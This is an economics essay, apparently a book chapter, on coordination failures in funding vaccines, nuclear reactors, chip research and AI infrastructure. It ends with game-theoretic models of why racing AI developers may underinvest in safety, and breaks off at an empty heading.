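A vaccine maker usually waits for regulatory approval before it builds much manufacturing capacity, because the investment is wasted if the vaccine fails. During the Covid-19 pandemic, waiting would have cost everyone else a great deal. *Expanding capacity for vaccines against Covid-19 and future pandemics* (Athey, Castillo and colleagues, 2022) estimates that the world's manufacturing capacity was worth an average of about $6,200 for each person it could vaccinate in a year. Doubling that capacity would have been worth about $870 for each additional person. Manufacturers charged only $4 to $60 per person. The paper estimates that having the world's capacity ready three months earlier was worth about $3 trillion, and Glennerster and colleagues cite another estimate of $1.6 trillion.

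A higher price per dose would not have given companies enough reason to deliver quickly, because a company earns the same price whether it delivers in a month or a year. Fines that matched the harm from late delivery would have bankrupted most companies. Glennerster and colleagues therefore recommend that governments pay most of the cost of early factories and also promise to buy the vaccine. The company should bear some of the risk so that it has a reason to control costs and to stay out if its vaccine is hopeless.

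The American program Operation Warp Speed used contracts of this kind, though some companies accepted only a promise to buy. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) reported that the government had committed about $13 billion by the end of 2020, and that in some cases it had taken on the financial risk of large-scale production during clinical trials. Regulators authorized two of the program's six vaccines in December 2020. By the end of January 2021, companies had released 63.7 million doses, about a third of the doses due by the end of March.

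Supporting several vaccines meant expecting some to fail. Glennerster and colleagues estimate that the six vaccines in late-stage trials in August 2020 each had a 22 or 29 percent chance of working, and that there was a 73 percent chance at least one would work. Vaccines of the same type tend to fail together, so the four with the best individual odds were not the best set of four. They had a 63 percent chance of including one that worked, and swapping one of them for a less promising vaccine of a different type raised this to 66 percent. Athey and colleagues calculated that the United States should have supported 27 vaccines and spent more than three times as much.

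It is hard to say how much of the speed came from the contracts, because governments had already paid for decades of research that the new vaccines depended on, and companies knew that people wanted a vaccine.

### Getting someone to build the first reactor

Utilities wait for others to build nuclear plants first. To end this stalemate, a sponsor has to make building first at least as attractive as building later. The Department of Energy's 2023 report listed options including pooled orders, insurance against cost overruns, grants that shrink with each new plant, and government ownership.

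In a pooled order, several utilities order the same design together and share the extra cost of the first unit. In the earlier example, each plant is worth $4,500 per kilowatt, the first costs $6,200, and each later one costs $3,600. If ten utilities split the total equally, each pays $3,860 and gains $640. A utility that stays out and buys a $3,600 plant five years later gains $900, but at a discount of 10 percent a year this is worth only about $530 today, so it does better to join. If the wait were only three years, staying out would be worth about $660, and the pool might fail because utilities would gain more by waiting.

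A pool can also lose the benefit of learning from the first plant. In the earlier example, where two firms can each build a plant for 60, a single owner gains 55.5 on average by building one first and waiting for the result, but only 30 by building both at once. A pool could let its members cancel later units if the first one fails, but this would make orders less certain for suppliers, who need those orders before they invest in making parts cheaply.

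A grant for the first plant alone avoids having to organize ten utilities. It would have to cover the first builder's loss of $1,700 per kilowatt plus the $530 that builder could gain by waiting, or about $2,230 in all. Grants could also continue for later plants in shrinking amounts, since the second and third builders may face extra costs too.

Overrun insurance addresses the fear of cost overruns that kept utilities out of the NuScale project. Suppose a plant is worth $7,000 per kilowatt and is equally likely to cost $5,000 or $9,000. A utility would break even on average, so a cautious one would refuse to build it. If the government agrees to pay half of any cost above $5,000, the utility pays at most $7,000 and can't lose money.

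But the insured utility also has less reason to control costs. Suppose it could prevent $150 of overruns by spending $100 on better supervision. Without insurance, it would come out $50 ahead. With half of its overruns covered, it would save only $75 and lose $25 overall, so it wouldn't spend the money. The government could limit its payments to the unavoidable costs of building a new design, but someone would have to decide which costs those were. The Department of Energy blamed more of the Vogtle plant's extra cost on the project's own inefficiencies than on its being the first of its kind, but an owner making an insurance claim would have a financial reason to blame the new design.

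### Research consortia

When companies depend on one another's investments, paying one of them accomplishes little if the others don't invest. A research consortium lets them plan and pay for the work together, as chipmakers did on a smaller scale by investing in ASML.

Fourteen American chipmakers founded the best-known consortium, Sematech, in 1987, when they were losing ground to Japanese competitors. The federal government paid about half of its budget, up to $100 million a year, until 1996. The members didn't want to share their manufacturing methods, so Sematech came to focus on the tools they all bought. Every member needed better tools, but none wanted to pay for improvements that its rivals could use for free.

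American chipmakers regained the lead in world sales in the early 1990s, but that is weak evidence that Sematech worked, because Intel's processors were selling very well and Japan's economy was in a slump. Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow compared the research spending of Sematech members with that of other American chipmakers. They estimated in 1996 that membership had reduced research spending by about 9 percent, or $300 million a year across all members.

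If Sematech had mainly started projects that no company dared to fund alone, research spending would probably have risen. The fall in spending suggests that it mostly saved companies from duplicating each other's research. This was useful, but the members got the savings themselves, so they had reason to pay for the consortium without a subsidy, as they did after the federal money ended.

Companies that meet to plan research may also agree not to compete. In 1969, the US Justice Department accused American carmakers of using a joint research agreement to delay pollution controls, and the companies settled that year. Tomaso Duso, Lars-Hendrik Röller and Jo Seldeslachts (2014) studied American research joint ventures and found signs of collusion in large networks of direct competitors. Ventures between companies that didn't compete with each other made those companies more efficient. This suggests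 that a consortium of chipmakers and toolmakers carries less risk of collusion than one made up only of chipmakers.

### When sponsors choose badly

Sponsors have to choose which projects to support, and the companies that know most about those projects also want the money. Kremer and colleagues note that a company with an almost finished product has more reason to lobby than one with an early idea. The company with the almost finished product may also press for technical requirements that exclude its rivals. Politicians tend to prefer projects that will succeed while they are still in office. These pressures favor projects that are close to completion, which are the most likely to go ahead without help.

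Sponsors are also hard to judge by their results. If each of six vaccines has about a one-in-four chance of working, most will probably fail even if the officials chose well. A sponsor that never backs a failure is probably too cautious, but officials who chose carelessly can also claim that their failures were to be expected.

A sponsor may also help its own side at the expense of others. Glennerster and colleagues point out that a country that reserves existing vaccine capacity makes other countries wait longer, whereas paying for new capacity eventually helps them too.

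Assurance contracts have a similar weakness. An entrepreneur who offers one can profit whenever a project is worth more to its backers than it costs, even if it endangers everyone else. If the three-firm project has a one-in-ten chance of an accident, a contract that brings the firms together would leave society worse off by 20 on average.

Governments sometimes reduce backers' financial risk by leaving other people with more of the risk of harm. Since 1957, American law has limited how much a reactor's owner must pay after a nuclear accident, because companies were unwilling to build reactors without a limit. If a government instead charged the three firms in advance for the 80 of expected harm, they would abandon the project, because they expect to gain only 60 from it.

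## Whether these problems have slowed AI development

In 2018, a skeptic had good reasons to expect that nobody would pay for very large AI models:

1. A leading model would cost more than any one backer could bear.
2. Much of the gain would go to users, and to rivals who copied the model.
3. Waiting was cheap, because a company could let others find out whether large models worked and then follow them.
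4. Backers needed one another, since a model is useless without chips, power and data centers, which different companies supply.

Similar conditions held back reactors, larger wafers and oil wells. AI companies went ahead anyway, so either the premises were false or something outweighed them.

### Who bet on very large models before 2022

OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT, began in late 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory with an announced funding commitment of $1 billion. But according to OpenAI (2024), the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Elon Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. In early 2017, its leaders tried to calculate how much computing power they would need for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at almost any intellectual task, and concluded that they would need billions of dollars a year. Musk agreed about the scale, writing in December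 2018 that "even raising several hundred million won't be enough". This account is OpenAI's side of a legal dispute with Musk, but it quotes his emails.

A nonprofit can't offer donors a share of any profit, so it can attract only people with other reasons to give. In March 2019, OpenAI set up a company whose first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, with anything above that going to the nonprofit. OpenAI (2019) said it would need to invest billions of dollars in computing and staff. An investor who expected either the full hundredfold return or nothing would break even on average with a 1 percent chance of success. The first very large investment came that July, when Microsoft invested $1 billion (Bass, 2019). In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, still expected to need more capital than any nonprofit had ever raised (Fortune, 2019).

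So the cost was too high for a charity, but large technology companies could easily have paid it. *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, a 2020 workshop paper by Levin and Maas, cites an estimate that the computing for OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost $12 million. Five technology companies then had research budgets of more than $10 billion a year, so training GPT-3 would have used about 0.1% of any one of those budgets. Some could have trained it for less than OpenAI did, because many corporate laboratories belonged to cloud companies and didn't pay market rates for computing (Fortune, 2019).

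Levin and Maas thought these companies held back because they didn't believe AGI was close. No AI laboratory had even a few billion dollars a year, and they reasoned that Silicon Valley would have been investing far more if one could have made a convincing case. Disbelief is not a collective action problem, because even a single company formed from all the technology companies in 2018 wouldn't have built large models if it had thought they were a dead end.

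But companies waiting for one another also do nothing, and each may take the others' caution as bad news. The response to GPT-3 helps separate the two explanations. OpenAI published its results in 2020, so a company that had only been waiting to see whether a model of that size worked could have started then. Google, DeepMind and a partnership between Microsoft and Nvidia trained larger models within two years. Investment surged later, after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 showed how many people wanted to use such a model. The research group Epoch AI finds that additions of AI computing capacity grew roughly sixfold in 2023.

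Many companies therefore seem to have doubted the demand as well as the technology. Waiting may have delayed AI development by a year or two, but there is little sign that companies thought very large models were worth building but held back because they lacked partners. OpenAI came closest to that position. Its leaders believed in the project but couldn't pay for it, and they needed two years to find a structure that would let others fund it.

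Being able to start small helped AI developers. A small language model works, and its results give some idea of what a larger one would do. Suppose a full-scale system costs 1,000 and has an even chance of being worth 1,500. A company that builds it outright loses 250 on average. If a trial model costing 10 would show whether the full system works, the company can run the trial first, stop if the result is bad, and expect to gain 240. A rival that waits for the result saves only the 10 spent on the trial, so even a small advantage from being first outweighs the saving.

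Real trials are less conclusive, and each one costs more than the last. Epoch AI estimates that the computing used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Still, investors had the results of each trial before they funded the next.

### Spending in late 2026

The four largest builders of data centers spent more than $210 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, up 84 percent from a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They also raised their spending plans for the full year.

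| Company | Plan for 2026 as of January ($ billion) | Plan as of October ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 |
| Google | 175–185 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | At least 140 (Fitzgerald's estimate) | 170 |

In 2020, Levin and Maas wrote that the private sector could not afford an AI project as large as the Manhattan Project or Apollo, at about $80 billion a year. These four companies planned to spend about nine times that, though some of the money pays for things other than AI, including Amazon's retail business.

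Josh You estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. That growth is slower than in 2023, but it has not stalled.

Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, puts American spending on data centers and the equipment in them at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 percent of the country's output. He estimates that this spending has raised output by only about 0.3 percent, because the United States imports most of the equipment. His estimate rises to about 0.6 percent when he includes the effect of the accompanying stock market boom.

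The model developers are in very different financial positions. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter, almost three times as much as a year earlier, and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. By that measure, it spent $2.09 for every dollar of revenue. Anthropic, its main rival, reported revenue of $16.96 billion and an operating loss of $567 million. The gap in revenue is partly due to accounting, because Anthropic counts all of its sales through cloud partners and OpenAI counts only its share of some.

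Anthropic's results weaken the premise that most of the gain from developing AI goes to others. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) reports that the company's revenue nearly covered its costs in a quarter when it spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure. In all of 2023, it had spent $433 million. Users and imitators may still be getting most of the benefit, but a developer needs to keep only enough to pay for the next model.

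### Why companies didn't wait

The premise that companies lose little by waiting failed most clearly, because they feared losing their place to a rival more than wasting money. In July 2024, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that the risk of investing too little was dramatically greater than that of investing too much. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that being too slow was the greater risk. Fitzgerald recounts that in October 2026 Amazon's Andy Jassy conceded it might be more convenient to spread the spending over 25 years, but said "that's not the world that we live in".

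Executives have reason to defend money they have already committed, but the spending is a real cost to their companies. Amazon, Google and Meta all spent more cash than they brought in during the third quarter of 2026.

The choice looks reasonable under fairly modest assumptions. Suppose a company wastes 100 if it builds data centers and the demand never comes, and loses 300 in future profit if it doesn't build and a rival serves the demand. Building is the better bet whenever demand has more than a 25 percent chance of arriving. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) describes the same two risks, that companies may build too much or may drive users to competitors, including Chinese ones.

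Waiting also helps less in AI than it does with reactors. A company can learn from a rival's model within days of its release, but it can't use the lesson without chips and power, which are scarce and have to be ordered years ahead. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, finds that demand for the output of AI models seems to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. The investment is also easier to undo, because a cloud company whose own models disappoint can rent its data centers to other developers, though this wouldn't help if demand for all AI fell at once.

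Apple is the main exception. It spent far less than its rivals on data centers, and in January 2026 it agreed to base its next models on Google's. Waiting may suit Apple because it earns its money from phones, and few of its customers will leave over who trained the model.

Racing also has costs. In a textbook contest, companies compete for a prize worth 100, and each company's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. Each of *n* identical companies does best to spend 100(*n* − 1)/*n*². Two companies spend 25 each, or 50 in total, while five spend 16 each, or 80 in total, for the same prize.

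AI spending also produces something useful, so only part of it is waste. *The AI investment race*, by Rungcharoenkitkul, models the boom as a contest for a few dominant positions and finds that companies invest too much. PwC Plus' summary of the paper, *BIS Working Papers No 1367*, puts investment around 50 percent above the best level for society, which would make about a third of it excessive.

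That estimate depends on how much AI benefits people who don't pay for it, and those benefits are still hard to see in the statistics. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that AI has had small effects on national productivity so far. If its benefits eventually spread as widely as those of ordinary corporate research, where the social return was about four times the private one, the race may be correcting underinvestment rather than causing overinvestment.

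Neither estimate includes possible harm to the public. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a winner-takes-all race in which making the possible catastrophe worse doesn't persuade any company to wait, because a company that waits can still suffer the catastrophe its rival causes. The rush to act before rivals has overcome fear of losing money as a reason to hold back, but it hasn't made fear of causing harm any less justified.

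### What could still stall the next step

The cost of a leading model was no obstacle for large companies in 2018, but it is becoming one. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that an AI campus using one gigawatt of power, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, costs $41 billion. That is about a fifth of what Amazon or Google planned to spend in 2026, and about a year of OpenAI's revenue at its third-quarter rate. A ten-gigawatt campus would use about two years of either company's entire budget. Van Nieuwerburgh expects the American buildout to require $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032.

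Most of that money goes into equipment that wears out or becomes obsolete. A one-gigawatt campus contains about $27 billion worth of this equipment. If it lasts six years, as Google generally assumes for its servers, it loses about $4.6 billion in value a year. If better chips make it worthless after three years, the yearly loss doubles.

The largest companies have paid for most of this from the cash their businesses generate, but they are starting to need many outside backers. Epoch AI finds that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta and Oracle has grown about 70 percent a year, while the cash coming in has grown 23 percent. The two trends crossed around the third quarter of 2026. If both trends continued, the companies would have to find 28 percent of their spending elsewhere after one year and 48 percent after two. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be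 unable to fund their AI buildout* reports that Alphabet has raised $85 billion by selling shares and that Amazon has sold bonds.

#### Suppliers that finance their customers

In September 2025, the chip designer Nvidia signed a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI installed data centers full of Nvidia's products. A few weeks later, Nvidia's competitor AMD offered OpenAI up to 160 million AMD shares for a cent each, in stages that depended partly on how many AMD chips OpenAI deployed.

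Such deals can make sense for a supplier. Suppose a chipmaker invests 40 in a developer, which adds 60 from other sources and buys chips for 100. If the chips cost 30 to make, the chipmaker is 30 ahead even if its stake in the developer becomes worthless. But if it could have sold the same chips to someone else for 100, which is more likely when chips are scarce, it has bet 40 on the developer.

The arrangement resembles ASML's deal with its customers, except that here the supplier funds the buyer. Both deals give buyer and supplier a stake in each other's success. But when the supplier provides the money, its sales look stronger than they are. Other investors see sales of 100, though 40 of that is the seller's own money. If the developer fails, the chipmaker loses both its stake and its customer. Rungcharoenkitkul finds that such circular financing, like debt, helps companies commit early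 and makes a bust more likely.

#### Power and chips

A shortage can occur without a coordination failure. Carollo and colleagues find that prices have risen for memory chips and other data center inputs, as happens when demand exceeds what factories can make. In October 2026, Microsoft cut its planned spending by $5 billion because other companies were late delivering data center capacity. In an international report on AI safety, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) consider it plausible that a lack of energy or data will slow AI progress by 2030.

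Coordination would be the problem if suppliers could expand but refused because they doubted that buyers would still be there. Suppliers have reason to be careful, since a power plant may last for decades while the chips it serves may last six years, and chip toolmakers still remember customers postponing orders for 300 mm tools. AI companies have responded by making commitments in advance. By the end of September 2026, Google alone had promised $924 billion in future purchases, plus $152 billion in leases that hadn't begun and other obligations.

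Common ownership also makes coordination easier. Google designs chips, runs data centers and trains models, so it doesn't have to negotiate with separate companies over each part. Epoch AI estimates that five companies held about 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. That is far fewer companies to coordinate than the dozens of utilities that the NuScale reactor needed.

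#### Cheaper rivals

The price of a given level of AI performance has fallen faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology, according to Epoch AI research described by Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch AI estimates that it drops 9-fold to 900-fold per year, depending on the task. A developer must therefore earn most of a model's revenue soon after releasing it.

If a model costs 60 to develop and earns 10 a month until a cheaper one matches it, the developer needs a lead of six months to break even. With a lead of four months, it loses 20, even if users gain several times that amount. So far, short leads have mostly made developers hurry. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) describes how pressure to justify trillions of dollars of investment pushes developers to outpace competitors and keep customers from switching to open-weight models, which anyone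 can download and run. But if imitation became fast enough, hurrying would no longer help, and spillovers would hold back investment as Nelson and Arrow described.

Computing power still limits how closely imitators can follow. Since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, where many of the open-weight developers are based, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*.

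#### A loss of confidence

OpenAI depends on investors' continued confidence. At its third-quarter rate, it would lose about $44 billion a year. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, so it could cover a year's losses by selling about 3.5 percent of the company. At a valuation of $250 billion, it would have to sell more than 17 percent, and each investor would have more reason to worry about whether later investors would follow. A fall in confidence could therefore cut off its funding even if its technology kept improving.

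The largest companies are safer, but opinions differ on how safe. Economists Wachter and Wachter (2026) warn in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* that the five largest American technology firms risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow in line with their spending. Epoch AI points out that the five companies it studied are still profitable, and increasingly so. Both can be true because accounting rules spread a data center's cost over its life, so most of the 2026 spending hasn't yet been deducted from the companies' profits.

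If lenders and shareholders stopped providing money, the big companies could still spend roughly what their businesses bring in, which is close to what they were spending in late 2026. Spending would probably stop growing, but most of the buildout could continue as long as customers kept paying. A fall in demand would be worse because it would reduce that income too. In Furman's model, the end of the boom would take about half a percentage point off American economic growth the following year, far short of a recession, though he cautions that this is only one model.

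### The dispute over a government backstop

On November 5, 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested at a Wall Street Journal event that the government could provide a "backstop", or guarantee, to make borrowing for chips cheaper. Critics took this as a request for a bailout. Friar wrote the same day that OpenAI wasn't seeking one and that the word had muddied her point. The next day, David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout, reasoning that if one leading AI company failed, others would take its place.

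Altman then wrote that OpenAI did not have or want government guarantees for its data centers. He said the company had discussed loan guarantees for American chip factories, which he considered a different matter. OpenAI had also asked the White House in October to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centers. At the time, it had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years and expected to end 2025 with annualized revenue of more than $20 billion.

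A guarantee that cut the interest on a $30 billion loan from 9 to 5 percent would save the borrower $1.2 billion a year. Supporters can argue that the whole country benefits from the infrastructure, and that private lenders charge for a risk that a government can spread across millions of taxpayers.

But an AI company large enough to need rescuing would probably fail in a general crash, when taxpayers were losing money too. Furman attributes about two-fifths of the rise in American public companies' value since ChatGPT's release to seven companies. A guarantee would also encourage more borrowing in an industry that may already be investing too much.

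Lenders were willing to finance data centers in 2025, so investment hadn't stalled and didn't need loan guarantees to restart it. The case for guaranteeing loans for chip factories is stronger. They take years to build, and they protect the whole industry against an interruption in supply from Taiwan, so no single chip buyer can keep that benefit for itself.

### A Manhattan Project or a CERN for AI

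Some people want governments to build advanced AI or pay companies to build it. In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to develop AGI before China does. It called for multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies. A government project wouldn't have to earn a profit, and it could put one authority in charge of chips, power and security.

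Money speeds up a project only when researchers know how to divide the work. Levin and Maas note that if the United States had spent 40 percent of its output on nuclear weapons in 1932, it probably still wouldn't have had a bomb by 1935. From 1983 to 1993, the Pentagon's research agency spent about $100 million a year on an early attempt at something like AGI, though nobody knew how to build it. By 2026, companies had a much clearer idea of what to build, but they were also spending far more than the Manhattan Project had cost, so it is hard to see what work governments could fund that companies hadn't already started.

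A national project could also make a rival government more afraid of falling behind. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that China would respond if the United States pursued such a lead, possibly by sabotaging the effort. In November 2025, the US government launched a narrower project, President Trump's Genesis Mission, which connects federal laboratories' computers and data so that scientists can use AI in their research. Trump's order compared the mission's urgency to that of the Manhattan Project.

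Supporters of a "CERN for AI" want countries to share a laboratory, as European governments do for particle physics. It could do research that companies neglect because the benefits would go to everyone, and give university scientists computers they can't afford. If rival countries joined, the laboratory might also make them less afraid of one another. In February 2025, the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, compared a plan for shared AI computing centers, backed by a €20 billion fund, to CERN.

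Such a laboratory would find it difficult to compete with the leading companies. Levin and Maas put the average cost of building CERN's Large Hadron Collider at about $475 million a year. The four big data center builders spent that much every five hours in the third quarter of 2026. By Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate, €20 billion would pay for roughly half a gigawatt of data center capacity. Each member country would also have reason to let the others pay, as happened with the Superconducting Super Collider, and members might disagree about who could use a powerful model. A shared laboratory makes more sense for funding neglected research than for building the largest models.

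### What would change the answer

Collective action problems probably delayed OpenAI's early work, and they still keep universities, charities and small countries from building leading models. They haven't stopped the industry as a whole, because a handful of companies were rich enough to go ahead without partners, could test the idea cheaply, and feared their rivals more than losing money.

The first of those advantages is weakening as the companies come to depend on outside money. But a fall in spending wouldn't by itself show a coordination problem, because spending could also fall if AI turned out to be worth less than investors had hoped.

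| If spending fell while... | The likely reason |
|---|---|
| customers wanted less AI at current prices | Further investment isn't worthwhile |
| customers still wanted more, but each lender was waiting for others to commit | Coordination failure among backers |
| users gained more from each new model, but imitators took the sales within weeks | Spillovers |
| developers had money and chips but let a rival train the next model first | Strategic delay |
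| developers had money and orders, but suppliers wouldn't expand for fear of a slump | A failure to coordinate complementary investments |

Developers might also slow down because they worry about harm to the public, but they would have to overcome the same fear of rivals that has kept investment going.

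## Why AI developers may spend too little on safety

AI safety work aims to keep AI systems from doing serious harm through accidents, misuse, or the pursuit of goals their makers didn't intend. Suppose a safety measure would cut the chance of an AI catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. If the catastrophe would cost the world $50 trillion, the measure is worth $50 billion to the world. If the developer would lose its entire value of $500 billion, the measure is worth only $0.5 billion to the developer. If the measure costs $2 billion, the developer won't pay for it, even though the world would gain 25 times that amount.

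Five such developers would together value the measure at $2.5 billion, so they would gain by sharing its cost, but each would gain more if the other four paid. If the measure cost $10 billion, the five wouldn't fund it even if they merged, because most of the loss would fall on people outside the industry, whom developers don't consider when they make agreements with each other. A country that expected to bear a quarter of the world's losses would value the measure at $12.5 billion and could sensibly pay for it alone.

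### Shared research and separate precautions

If one developer finds a reliable way to detect deception by an AI model and publishes it, every other developer can use it. Safety research therefore has spillovers, as ordinary research does. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, lists these spillovers and high upfront costs among the reasons to expect too little safety research.

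Precautions are different because each developer has to take its own. It has to test its models, guard them against theft, and delay a release when the tests go badly. If five developers each have an independent 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is 4.9 percent. If one of them is careless and has a 10 percent chance instead, the total is 13.5 percent. Even if the other four eliminated their own risks, the total would still be 10 percent. The least careful developer largely determines the risk for everyone, much as the lowest effort determined everyone's pay in the experiments with Texas students.

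Someone also has to prepare for failures that get past the precautions. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that developers neglect this preparation because its benefits are spread widely, while the burden falls on whoever slows down or keeps emergency capacity in reserve. He cites experiments on climate change in which groups stopped contributing toward preventing a disaster when they didn't know how much was needed.

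### A race among teams that all fear disaster

Competition makes precautions more expensive, because a rival can use the time that a careful developer spends on testing. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple model of this, which a journal published in 2016. It works as follows:

1. Each of *n* teams has a random capability between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1.
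2. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the AI.
3. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
4. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works.

Enmity, *e*, ranges from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When *µ* is large, capability mostly decides the race, so a team gains little by skimping on safety.

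Suppose that no team knows any team's capability, even its own. They all choose the same *s*, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *es* to it. But it also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

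*es*/*µ* = 1/*n*, or *s* = *µ*/(*en*).

If this is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. When *µ* is 2 and *e* is 1, two teams choose complete safety, but five teams choose a safety level of only 0.4.

If every team's capability is public, the leader has to worry about the runner-up, whose capability is lower by *Δ*. The runner-up can win by setting its safety just below *s* − *Δ*, where *s* is the leader's safety. Winning this way is worth about *s* − *Δ* to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The runner-up therefore gains by overtaking whenever *Δ* is less than *es*, and the leader prevents this by lowering its own safety to *Δ*/*e*. A leader that is 0.2 ahead of a bitter rival (*e* = 1) accepts an 80 percent chance of disaster.

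The table applies the model's formulas to a race with *µ* at 2.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No one's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Less enmity always makes the race safer, and having fewer teams usually does too. But more teams can be safer when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. With *µ* at 5 and *e* at 0.5, the risk is 3 percent with two teams and 1.3 percent with five. Only weak teams take big risks in that case, and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others. The risk is always lowest, or tied for lowest, when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own.

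These percentages aren't forecasts, because the model assumes that an AI built without precautions is certain to cause a disaster and that each unit of safety reduces progress by one unit. But even though the teams in the model bear all the harm from a disaster, they still race into risks that all of them would like to avoid. A real developer that bears only a small part of the harm has even less reason to be careful.

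### What later models change

In the original model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck, so a small lead only somewhat improves a country's chance of winning. This reverses part of the result about information. In their main example, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only if a lead of 0.2 gives at least about a 77 percent chance of winning. When luck matters more than that, public knowledge is safer, because a country that can see it is far behind stops taking risks.

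In the missile race of the 1950s, for example, the Soviet Union exaggerated its arsenal, and the United States, believing it was behind, rushed to build long-range missiles. By 1961, the Americans had 40 and the Soviets had 4.

Emery-Xu and his coauthors also consider races in which either country's tests, not just the winner's, can cause a disaster. Each country then gets less of the benefit of its own care, so both become less careful.

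*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, examines which countries cut corners on safety. A country that is far behind the leader, or only moderately hostile to it, tends not to. A bitter rival that is fairly close behind may gamble on a technology it doesn't yet understand. In that case, the danger can fall once the rival catches up.

Better safety research doesn't always help in these models, because it can encourage developers to take more risk. For example, a developer might have to choose between a fast design with a 10 percent chance of disaster and a slow one with a 2 percent chance. If it won't accept more than 6 percent, it uses the slow design. If a discovery then halves both risks, the fast design's risk falls to 5 percent, so the developer switches to it and the chance of disaster rises from 2 percent to 5. *Announcing the SPT Model web app for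 AI governance* similarly describes a case in which everyone knows about a safety breakthrough and the systems companies release remain as risky as before.

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that subsidizing careful developers doesn't reliably improve safety unless they are much more careful than their competitors. This matters because every laboratory can believe it is the careful one. In an interview with Gilson (2026), the Stanford economist Charles Jones called the AI race a classic prisoner's dilemma, in which each laboratory reasons that the others will go ahead anyway and that it may be safer than they are.

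The models' conclusions differ on so many points that policy should not be based on any one of them alone. *Information in risky technology races*, a post about this line of work, warns against relying heavily on any single model, including its authors' own.

### When rivals can keep to a standard

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) asked what would make AI companies more likely to cooperate on safety. They used "cooperation" to mean that each company keeps its safety work at an acceptable level and expects the others to do the same, while they all still compete for customers.

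Suppose that two developers earn 10 each if both are careful and 4 each if both are careless. If only one is careful, it earns 2 and the careless one earns 12. Carelessness then pays 2 more whatever the other does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. Now suppose that some customers leave a careless developer when they have a careful one to turn to. The careless developer earns 9 instead of 12, and the careful one earns 3 instead of 2. A developer that thinks its rival will be careful with probability *p* should be careful if

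10*p* + 3(1 − *p*) > 9*p* + 4(1 − *p*),

which means *p* above one half. The customers have turned the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt.

Askell and her coauthors name five things that favor cooperation, and each corresponds to a number in this example:

- more trust that the other will cooperate (a higher *p*)
- a larger gain when both cooperate (the 10)
- a smaller loss from cooperating alone (the 3)
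- a smaller gain from taking advantage of a careful rival (the 9)
- a worse result when neither cooperates (the 4)

If being careful becomes more profitable, each developer has more reason to trust that its rival will be careful. Companies can build trust by letting outsiders see what they do, but they can lose it quickly. Mengesha notes that Anthropic's proposals allow it to lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a dangerous capability threshold without them. This protects Anthropic from being the only careful developer, but it also means one careless company could lead others to relax their safeguards.

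Drug companies also gain by reaching the market early, yet they don't usually race to the bottom on safety. Askell and her coauthors think this is because regulators, courts and customers penalize carelessness. They also concede that being first may not be worth much in AI, in which case developers would have less reason to neglect safety. But executives' fear of falling behind suggests that they think it is worth a great deal.

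### The race in the laboratory

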